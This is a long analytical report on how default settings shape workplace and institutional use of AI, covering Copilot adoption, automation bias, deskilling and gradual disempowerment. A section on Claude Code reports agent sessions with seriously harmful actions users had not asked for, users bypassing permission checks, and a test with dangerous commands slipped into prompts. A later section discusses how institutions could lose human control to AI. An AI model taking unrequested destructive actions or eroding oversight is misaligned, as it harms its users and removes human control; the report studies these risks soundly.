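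The number of conversations per user nearly doubled in the year to July. This is the best sign of deeper use, because selling more seats would not by itself produce that increase. Millward reported that daily users rose by nearly 50% in the quarter to September and more than fivefold over the year. Some of this growth must come from new seats, however, and Microsoft did not give the starting number.

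The sceptical figures are no better documented. Several outlets reported in the summer of 2026 that only 20% to 30% of people with paid Copilot used it in a given week. Windows Latest attributed the figure to an unnamed industry report, Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* to unnamed "enterprise surveys", and IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* to a leaked memo by Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot. The origin matters because a figure from an internal memo would probably rest on Microsoft's own logs, while a survey figure depends on who answered and how they understood the question.

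The same articles multiplied the 20% to 30% by the share of customers with a paid seat, then about 4.5%, and concluded that about 1% of Microsoft's commercial customers use paid Copilot each week. With 30 million seats, the same calculation gives between 1.3% and 2%. Both results exclude Copilot Chat users, and both mostly reflect how few people have the paid version rather than how those who have it use it.

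Holmes reported in *Applied AI* that Nadella and his deputies at Microsoft had warned that many employees at large companies paying for Copilot did not use it much. The 37% from the experiment is still the only weekly usage figure with a published method. Use per licence has probably risen since 2024, but Microsoft has not published the data needed to tell by how much.

Surveys of workers avoid some of these problems by asking about any AI tool. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a Gallup survey from February 2026 in which half of US employees used AI at work and 28% did so daily or weekly. Human Progress' *Organizational AI adoption increases significantly* reports that 41% said their organisation had integrated AI tools in the same quarter, and 47% said so in the next. At least 9% of employees were therefore using AI in the first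 of those quarters without knowing of any adoption by their organisation. These employees did not start using AI because of a default in their employer's software.

### Rollouts in government

Several governments have tested Copilot by giving licences to selected staff. In the UK, 20,000 civil servants had it for three months in late 2024, and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade did not find good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Australia ran a trial with about 7,600 public servants in the first half of 2024, and about a third of them used Copilot daily. Neither country compared opt-in with opt-out access.

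NHS England, which runs the health service in England, is now giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff. Microsoft told investors that this followed a trial in which Copilot saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. That is about 3.6 hours over a five-day week, nearly three times the 1.3 hours of email time that a licence saved in the experiment. The comparison is rough, because Copilot can save time on tasks other than email and health workers have different jobs. People may also overstate the time they save when they estimate it themselves, and not everyone with a licence will use Copilot.

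In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would offer their chatbots to the government for a nominal $1. The low price makes it easier for an agency to agree, but the agency still has to accept the offer and set up accounts for its staff. The offer is therefore opt-in for the agency, whether or not the agency then makes the tool a default for its employees. When the introductory price ends, an agency whose staff have got used to the tool will find it harder to give up.

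In December 2025 the US military opened GenAI.mil, a website that at first offered Google's Gemini, to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, who did not have to apply for a licence. Within about two months, the defence department said that more than a million people had used the site, a count that includes people who logged in only once. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also strongly encouraged people to use AI every day when the site launched, so the total cannot show how much of the use was due to his encouragement and how much to the site being available.

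### Why use differs so much between workplaces

The 66 firms in the Copilot experiment gave their staff the same tool on the same terms. Workers used it in 6.3% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest use, and in 75% at the firm with the highest. The firm a person worked for accounted for 26% of the variation in how often workers used Copilot. Their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents accounted for 12%, and their industry for about 5%. Something about individual firms therefore mattered a lot, even though availability was the same everywhere. Dillon and colleagues suspect training or management, but had no data on either.

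Encouragement from employers may well affect whether workers use AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in occupations where chatbots could be useful and found that 41% had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023, as Dillon and colleagues note. In their later survey, 83% of workers had used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where employers did not.

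The gap of 36 percentage points is large, but employers did not encourage staff at random. A firm whose work suits chatbots has more reason to promote them, and its staff would have used them more anyway. Encouragement also tends to come with other support, such as training or the firm's own chatbot. Nearly half of the Danish workers whose employers gave no encouragement still used chatbots. Widespread use also need not transform a workplace, since Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on earnings or working hours.

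Pressure from managers may have increased AI use among Microsoft's own sales staff. Adoption there rose from 20% to over 70% in a year, according to Futurism's *Abandon Ship*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. An executive attributed the rise to employees becoming more comfortable with AI, but the company had also pushed them hard and asked them to quantify how they used tools like Copilot. They presumably already had access to Copilot before the rise, so availability alone does not explain it. Some of the new use may also be for show, because employees who must report on their AI use have a reason to produce some.

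Other surveys also suggest that the employer matters. Gallup found that support from managers was closely tied to stronger adoption, and suggested that access may only help employees get started. Microsoft (2026) reported that factors such as culture and managers' support accounted for 67% of the benefits that workers said they got from AI, and individual factors such as mindset for 32%. These figures describe reported benefits, not use. Microsoft sells to employers and so has an interest in this result, but the result is consistent with the differences between firms in the experiment.

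Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports a similar pattern among employed people who use AI. Of those with a subscription from their employer, 76% used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own and 38% of those on free versions. Epoch AI cautions that the cause is unclear. Employers may get people to use AI by paying for it, or they may pay for the people who already use it most.

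Training should help, because a chat assistant is useless to someone who does not know what to ask it. Holmes describes IT executives who said that many of their workers weren't good at using AI. Microsoft responded by offering some large customers money for training when they bought Copilot, which suggests that it does not expect switching the tool on to be enough. The experiment is only weak evidence of how well training works, since weekly use was highest at the start, when some firms held training sessions, and then fell by a third.

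### Quality, and whether AI seems normal

Some people decide against an AI tool after trying it or hearing about it. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people with experience in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about the AI tools in those fields. Interviewees worried about invented facts, opaque recommendations and who would be blamed for a mistake. One public health worker compared AI-written social media posts to an intern's work, good enough to play with but not to publish.

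These objections concern the product and the job, so a default cannot resolve them, but it can give people the chance to change their minds. One clinician said that colleagues had been wary at first and became more interested as the technology improved and their hospital launched a secure chatbot for everyone. The interviews are too few to show how common this is. They fit the search experiment, in which some Google users came to like Bing after using it, although those users had agreed to use Bing for two weeks, while the clinicians had to decide to try the chatbot.

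People may also hold back because using AI seems odd or slightly improper where they work. One of Yu and colleagues' interviewees said it was now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) tested how such norms affect people's feelings. They asked people in the UK to imagine being a new analyst at a consulting firm who must write a market report and can get help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst.

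The story had eight versions. In each, the newcomer saw that either colleagues or the boss usually used AI or usually asked the analyst, and then followed their example or went against it. The report always disappointed the client. Participants rated how much they regretted the choice in the story. They felt more regret when the newcomer had gone against the norm, and more when the newcomer had used AI instead of asking the analyst. The extra regret about AI was smaller where using AI was normal. Whether the norm came from colleagues or the boss made no significant difference.

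If people expect to feel this way, the first person in an office to use AI takes a bigger emotional risk than the twentieth, so use could spread slowly at first and faster once it is common. But the participants did not choose between AI and the analyst, because the choice was fixed in the story, and nobody measured whether they would use AI in a real job. The story also always ended badly, and an analyst whose AI-assisted report had pleased the client might not regret ignoring the norm.

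An opt-out default might make AI seem normal, just as some people read a default as a recommendation. But the newcomer in the story saw other people using AI, and a taskbar icon doesn't show that. The default might have more influence where colleagues can see the results, such as when Copilot posts a summary after a meeting. Employees might also be more willing to use a tool that their employer switched on for everyone, because they would have more of an excuse if they made a mistake with it than if they had turned it on themselves.

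### An experiment that would separate the default from everything else

None of these studies randomly made the same AI tool opt-in at some workplaces and opt-out at others. Without such a trial, the effect of the default is hard to separate from the effects of other things employers do. Employers who switch AI on by default may also train their staff and praise them for using it.

A good trial would randomly assign whole workplaces to opt-in or opt-out, because colleagues influence each other and administrators often set defaults for everyone. Both groups would need the same price, training and announcements, and opting in would have to be as easy as opting out. Researchers would count weekly users as a share of all staff, rather than of those with the tool on, since people who opt in are likely to be keener. The trial would have to run for two or three years to see whether the opt-in workplaces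 catch up, as employees in opt-in pension plans partly did.

The Copilot experiment gives a rough idea of how large the trial would have to be. Since people at the same firm resemble each other in how much they use AI, adding more staff at each firm soon stops helping, and the number of firms matters more. The variance of a workplace's average use is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m]

where σ is the standard deviation of use between individuals, ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the workplace, and m is the number of staff measured there. In the experiment, the share of weeks in which a person used Copilot had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and firms accounted for about 26% of the variation. With 100 staff at each workplace, the variance is 0.09 × (0.26 + 0.74 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.024, which means that workplace averages would typically differ by about 15 points even with the same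 default.

Researchers would need about 75 workplaces in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the two defaults, at the usual 5% significance level. Microsoft's experiment had 66 firms, so a trial of this size is realistic. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 300, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. The true figures might be higher or lower, since everyone in the experiment had access and had joined a study.

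A third group of workplaces could require staff to make an active choice. If use there was close to that in the opt-out group, it would suggest that people in opt-in offices would have chosen to use AI but were missing or postponing the decision. If it was closer to that in the opt-in group, the opt-out default would be adding users who did not particularly want the tool. The trial should also test a chat window separately from a feature that puts a draft in front of people, because employees have to seek out a chat window but may use the draft without deciding to.

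Vendors could run this trial more easily than anyone else, since they set the initial default and already log use. Microsoft accidentally created something like it. From January 2026, it had Claude on by default for most business customers and off for those in Europe, so it could compare the two groups' use of Claude. But the European customers also faced different data protection terms, and the comparison would show how a default affects the choice of supplier, not whether it gets anyone to start using AI.

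## When does using AI become relying on it?

An employee opens a customer's email and finds that an AI has already drafted a reply. They can send it, edit it, or delete it and write their own. The draft is a default within a single task, because its wording goes to the customer unless the employee changes it. A recommendation that appears before a manager has read the file has much the same effect, and so does a summary that people read instead of opening the report.

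Some software applies a single default to many decisions at once. According to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), most commercial AI writing tools let users accept a batch of suggestions together by default. The paper describes an experiment with students in which four of the eight AI suggestions were deliberately flawed, so a student who accepted the whole batch would have accepted four bad suggestions.

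### Checking an answer instead of finding one

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny, while anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one encounters, whatever its source. A clerk who keeps a figure that software has entered in a form may trust the software, or may have started from that figure and found no strong reason to change it, and the completed form would look the same in both cases.

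A prefilled answer also changes the clerk's job. Instead of finding the figure, the clerk only has to decide whether to object to the one already in the box. Opting out of the default means objecting, which usually takes more work than agreeing.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied how much work it took to reject an AI's answer. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that the AI had supposedly picked out, and asked whether the figure was correct. About half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to say that it was wrong.

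People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer of the AI's figures, whether those figures were wrong or right. They let more errors through, but their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Whether an organisation should make it harder to object in this way depends on how often its AI is wrong and whether accepting a wrong figure does more harm than rejecting a right one.

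The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could not recognise without understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. So a reviewer who keeps finding typing mistakes may seem careful while missing the errors that take expertise to spot.

People with favourable views of AI missed more of its errors than sceptics, although Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for fewer than half the participants. A small bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

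### When the advice appears

Software can show its advice immediately, wait until someone asks for it, or require the person to make a judgement first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared these designs in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly for three meals out of four.

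In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants saw the AI's advice immediately. Others saw it only after they clicked a button, made their own choice, or waited 30 seconds. The researchers call these delays "cognitive forcing functions" because they are meant to make people think before they see the answer.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice held back |
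|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, holding back its advice more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three ways of holding it back did not differ significantly. Across all the meals, the timing of the advice made almost no difference, which suggests that people who had to wait or ask also followed good advice slightly less often.

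An organisation could therefore test two designs, find the same average accuracy, and miss a large difference in how staff handle the AI's errors. This may help explain why timing seemed to matter little in a later trial. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, while those who gave their own opinion first averaged 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards.

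The three-point difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better, so making people commit to an answer first can worsen their decisions when the advice is good. The AI on its own scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so there were few AI errors for a delay to guard against. Committing first may also have influenced the AI, because the transcripts suggested that it was taking the doctor's answer into account even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently.

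Letting people choose whether to ask for advice may do little to protect them if asking is easy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the AI's advice would almost always be wrong.

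In one experiment, participants could press a button to request AI advice on each question. People said "I don't know" to 32% of the questions without AI and 2% with it. In the next experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share fell from 35% to 1%. The results were similar because people who could choose requested advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions.

Access to this advice on request also cut correct answers from 28% to 11%. In an earlier experiment in the series, such access raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 points. When the researchers paid 10 cents for a correct answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, people asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but with AI they still said "I don't know" to only 8% of questions.

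These numbers measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often office AI gives it. Three newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were often right on all but the hardest question. But when an employee puts a plausible figure in a report where they would otherwise have left a blank, the next reader will find it harder to see the gap.

AI summaries have more influence when people read them first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to consider buying products for a friend. Participants read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, in one order or the other. On a five-point scale, the summary moved their opinion about 0.9 points in its direction when it came first and about 0.4 when it came after the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence in either position.

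When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews. This is reassuring about people who read both, but a summary at the top of a long document is meant to let people skip the rest. The researchers had also rewritten some summaries to reverse their meaning, which made the disagreements starker than most readers would encounter.

People's ratings of an AI may not reveal how much it influences them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three shares, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the participant's values and circumstances, the proportion who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. Because no ranking was clearly right,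 the result shows reliance but not necessarily overreliance. A workplace survey of satisfaction with an AI assistant could miss a similar increase in reliance.

Adding friction does not always reduce reliance on AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three measures meant to make people think first failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The same paper describes five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

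### Doctors' messages and court files

Doctors have used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages much less readily than the laboratory results might suggest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots, mainly in the inbox of Epic's medical record system, clinicians rarely used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use before sending them. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. Many clinicians felt their workload had fallen, but measurements did not consistently show that they saved time.

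A doctor can often write a short reply from memory, so the AI draft is easy to ignore, and the doctor is also responsible for what the message says. Editing shows that someone looked at the draft, but a doctor might shorten the greeting and miss a wrong dose.

People can also rely on AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on test cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In other studies in the review, wrong AI suggestions made people reading mammograms much less accurate and misled even physicians trained to use AI. Professional knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

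A study of court files came closer to that ideal. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested a tool for cases in which a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond. The court can then rule for the company in a "default judgment", a legal term unrelated to software settings. Staff at the main court in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each case, which averages 55 pages.

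Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review 12 cases each, with or without an AI tool that assessed whether a case met each legal requirement and linked its reasons to passages in the file. With the tool, average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, a relative gain of 6.0%, and students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Of the 18 cases in which the company had asked for too much money, students caught 94% with the tool and 61% without it.

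Students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it had judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from following correct advice. The links to the file probably helped, because checking a date through a link was much quicker than searching 55 pages for it.

The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, which court staff do not have. With four minutes, staff might check fewer of the tool's recommendations, but they might also benefit more from the tool because the existing review is weak. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had not rejected any, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. When a student ran out of time, the test website marked every unanswered requirement as satisfied by default, which favoured the company.

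### From availability to unchecked reliance

This illustration shows how many of 1,000 staff, under each default, have an assistant, use it, and rely on it without checking. The shares who have the assistant are similar to those for the parents' text alerts, and the 40% share who use it under opt-out is close to the weekly usage rate in the Copilot experiment. The other figures are invented.

| Out of 1,000 staff | Opt-out | Opt-in |
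|---|---|---|
| Have the assistant | 950 (95%) | 110 (11%) |
| Use it | 380 (40% of those who have it) | 88 (80%) |
| Accept its answer | 304 (80% of users) | 70 (80%) |
| Do not check the answer | 152 (50% of those who accept) | 35 (50%) |

Multiplying the shares gives the proportion of staff who rely on AI without checking it: 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 15% under opt-out and 0.11 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 3.5% under opt-in. This gap is about fourfold, compared with an almost ninefold gap in availability, because people who opt in are keener users.

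People who are keener on AI may also check its answers less, as those with favourable views of it seemed to do in the emissions experiment. If 70% of those who opted in accepted answers without checking, staff who opted in and didn't check would make up 4.9% of all staff, and the gap would shrink to about threefold.

Automatically showing people a draft could change unchecked reliance more than the default setting does. If 90% of the staff who had the feature saw a draft, and they accepted and checked drafts at the same rates as before, unchecked reliance under opt-out would reach 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 34%. If they accepted only 20% of the drafts, as wary doctors might, it would be just under 9%.

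If one AI answer in ten contained an error that the person could have caught, 1.5% of staff would over-rely on AI for each piece of work under opt-out, and 0.35% under opt-in. These figures count each answer separately, but a colleague may base a decision on someone else's unchecked summary.

### When AI acts instead of advising

People seem more reluctant to let AI act for them than to ask its opinion. In November 2026, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues had 121 people read three AI advisers' answers to everyday dilemmas, then choose which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026). Participants chose none of the advisers 12% of the time when the task was to consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

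The tasks were hypothetical, and most choices still went to one of the advisers. But if people have similar reservations at work, fewer would opt in to an agent that acts than to one that advises, so turning on the power to act by default could override more people's preferences. Many agents ask permission before each action, which is meant to address this.

Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and running software, asked by default for approval before writing each file or running each command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026). The company called this a safe default, but it meant that users could not start a large task and walk away.

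Users approved 97% of Claude's requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users had stopped reading the requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for a whole task, so they were willing to object when the decision was larger and came up less often.

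Many users had also found ways to avoid the approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. These users had overridden the ask-first preset and given up the oversight it gave them.

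To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

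The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with real code. Part of the decline could also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The decline occurred within one session, while the growing use of approval rules could reflect longer experience with the program. Both trends are consistent with people paying less attention to a question once they have answered it many times without trouble.

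Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and small-team plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a second AI system checks each of Claude's actions and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The user hears about an action only if Claude can't find a safer way to continue, or if the system keeps blocking it. People who had set a different default kept it. Large organisations had to opt in at first, and their administrators would get notice before that changed. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the smaller plans.

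The automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw and missed the other 116. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

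All these figures come from the company that sells the agent, which also reports that business customers in auto mode complete about 25% more pieces of code. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason. The evidence suggests that when the default is to ask for approval constantly, a person can be formally in charge of hundreds of actions they barely look at. Auto mode is probably safer for routine commands, but it also makes it normal to let the agent decide. The high rejection rate for plans suggests another possible default, in which the software asks people about a few large decisions and leaves routine commands to the automatic check.

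### Loss of skill

A person who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at the work, and so worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a 2025 Polish study of examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards.

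A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients. But the study compared results before and after the change, so something else that changed in the meantime may have caused the fall, such as which patients came or how busy the clinics were. Sánchez treats such comparisons as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

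| Share with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but the trial found no lasting learning. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which would be almost as large as the loss in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different growths.

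Even if doctors did lose skill, the clinic would not necessarily perform worse while the AI is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss would matter when the system failed, or when it missed a growth that the doctor would once have spotted. Losing skill would also make the AI harder to give up, which affects how much control an institution keeps.

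Neither colonoscopy study shows what happens to people who have used AI for years. The Norwegian doctors each did between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with the system on, and some of the less experienced ones did fewer than 30 once they no longer had it. Writing a contract or assessing a benefit claim also takes different skills from spotting a polyp on a screen, and those skills may fade at a different rate.

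## Could defaults speed the gradual loss of human control over institutions?

An institution that finds AI hard to give up has lost some freedom of choice, but people may still run it and it may still serve them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could change as institutions come to need people less. They expect competition to drive most of the change and do not name default settings as a cause. The idea that defaults could speed it up extends their argument, and could be wrong even if they are right.

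### Why institutions serve people

Most governments get much of their money by taxing people, which gives them a reason to keep those people educated and healthy enough to be productive. They also need officials to apply their rules, and police and soldiers to enforce them, and any of these people can object or refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep states roughly in line with what citizens want. They compare ordinary states with those that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

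Firms need people to do the work and buy the products. In the US, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Ideas have also depended on people, because beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities.

Suppose AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply. A tax office that runs on AI has no clerks who might refuse an improper order, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies loses little when its citizens stop cooperating. Strikes achieve little if the employer doesn't need the strikers. AI systems may also be better than people at whatever an institution already rewards, including things that harm the public. All this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its institution asked.

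Competition would push institutions in the same direction. A company whose staff check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and countries face similar pressure from one another. Kulveit and colleagues quote earlier research on competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

One institution might correct another. If wages disappeared, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for money just when the state depended less on them. In a blog post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit writes that people in conversation often say the state will fix the economy, then that culture and democracy will fix the state. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but thinks they overlook that all these systems would depend less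 on people at the same time.

No society has run without human labour, so nobody has seen what institutions do when they stop needing people. Oil states are an imperfect comparison, since they still need officials and soldiers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework, even for military AI alone, and that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

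### Adoption without a decision

Kulveit and colleagues describe firms adopting AI because they expect an advantage, but a default can bring AI into an institution that hasn't considered whether it would help. Open Contracting Partnership (2025), which works on public procurement, reports that government agencies often get AI outside procurement, through features built into existing tools, free pilots, grants or academic partnerships. Pitt Cyber's *Procuring Public Sector AI*, a university guide, cites Copilot as an example of AI that comes with ordinary software purchases.

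Procurement usually makes somebody write down what a tool is for and gives others a chance to object. A software update can add the same tool without either step. An agency may later find that its staff use AI to assess applications, although it never asked whether they should.

Much AI in private firms also lacks formal approval. TechTarget cites a February 2026 poll of 500 American technology and business executives by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. In the same poll, 78% of leaders said that adoption was outpacing their company's ability to manage it. But departments chose to start these projects, so the poll shows weak central control rather than the effect of defaults. It also suggests that a good deal of AI would spread without defaults.

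TechTarget also warns that a later software update could reverse an administrator's decision to turn a feature off. An institution that didn't want AI might then have to turn it off several times, while one content to have it would need to do nothing.

There is fair evidence that institutions acquire AI without deciding to. None of these sources tracks whether agencies then handed any decisions over to it, and many agencies may have ignored the new feature.

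### The same change in thousands of institutions

Institutions usually adopt a technology at different times, so when one hospital tries it, others can see what happens before they commit. A change of default removes this delay. On 9 December, Microsoft will switch on Claude for every European customer that has made no selection. If something goes wrong, these customers will find out at the same time, and few similar organisations without Claude will be left for comparison.

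Central purchasing can have the same effect inside a government. Open Contracting Partnership reports that central technology agencies in the United States and other countries increasingly negotiate AI contracts for all departments. This can be efficient, but it leaves fewer people making the decisions. If one administrator keeps a vendor's default, it could then apply to the tax office, the courts and the schools.

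*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated. Suppose an AI model tends to overlook a certain kind of error in benefit claims. If only the benefits office uses the model, an auditor or a journalist may notice the error, but if they use the same model to read the files, they may miss it too. This matters because the gradual disempowerment argument depends partly on whether institutions can still correct one another.

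The simultaneous switch is well documented, but correlated failures of oversight from an office default are so far only possible. The Claude setting might even reduce the risk, because it gives organisations a second supplier's models alongside OpenAI's. Staff also don't change their habits on the day the setting changes. In the Copilot experiment, use varied widely between firms whose staff had the same tool.

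### The cost of going back

A default that is easy to change in the first week may be hard to change five years later, because by then the institution may have moved staff to other jobs, stopped training their replacements and arranged its records to suit the software. The institution has reached lock-in once abandoning the software is harder than never adopting it would have been.

Some of this loss of control can happen before AI does the work well. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the task. A law firm that expects software to draft its contracts might hire fewer trainees this year, and so have fewer experienced lawyers in ten years, whether or not the software works as expected. A default could encourage this by making the AI assistant seem permanent, but nobody has tested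 whether it does.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, illustrates lock-in with railway gauges (the distance between the rails). American railways had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Jedlička argues that such outcomes often depend less on which technology is better than on coordination, money already spent, and small or accidental events. A vendor's default could be one of those events, but a setting is much easier to change than a railway, so it would have a comparable effect only if people had built a lot of work around it.

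The evidence that individuals lose skill when they use AI is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show, and there is even less evidence about whole institutions. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that an institution without experts could rebuild its expertise in theory but would not find the money, because urgent problems would always take priority. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Measures such as procedures for challenging AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These dates follow from Sahoo's assumptions about institutions that already use AI far more capable than an office assistant, so they illustrate the claim that going back becomes too expensive but are not evidence for it.

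### When using AI looks normal

One institution's use of AI can give others a reason to use it. If applicants use AI to write much longer applications, the officials who read them may need AI to keep up. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in culture, where people who avoid AI may find it harder to take part. They compare this with the law, where people already need lawyers to deal with the courts.

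A default could make this stage come sooner by putting AI in front of everyone. The regret experiment by Kornowicz and colleagues suggests that norms matter, but it did not test defaults.

Imposing AI may also turn people against it. Jedlička cites reactance theory, which holds that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom try to get it back. Staff who cannot remove an assistant may resent it more than they would have resented an invitation to try it. Of the four ways defaults might speed up a loss of control, this one has the weakest support, because a default could make AI either more or less acceptable.

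### A small model of timing and lock-in

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when a default would change how fast institutions adopt AI and when it would change how many end up with it. In the model, many institutions would each gain or lose from having an AI system, with net benefits spread evenly from −10 to +10. The burden of changing a setting is 4 on the same scale.

If the system is opt-in, only institutions that would gain more than 4 turn it on, which is 6 ÷ 20 = 30% of them. If it is opt-out, only institutions that would lose more than 4 by keeping it turn it off, so 14 ÷ 20 = 70% keep it. Now suppose AI improves, raising every institution's benefit by the same amount.

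| Rise in every benefit | New range of benefits | Adoption under opt-in | Adoption under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to +10 | 30% | 70% |
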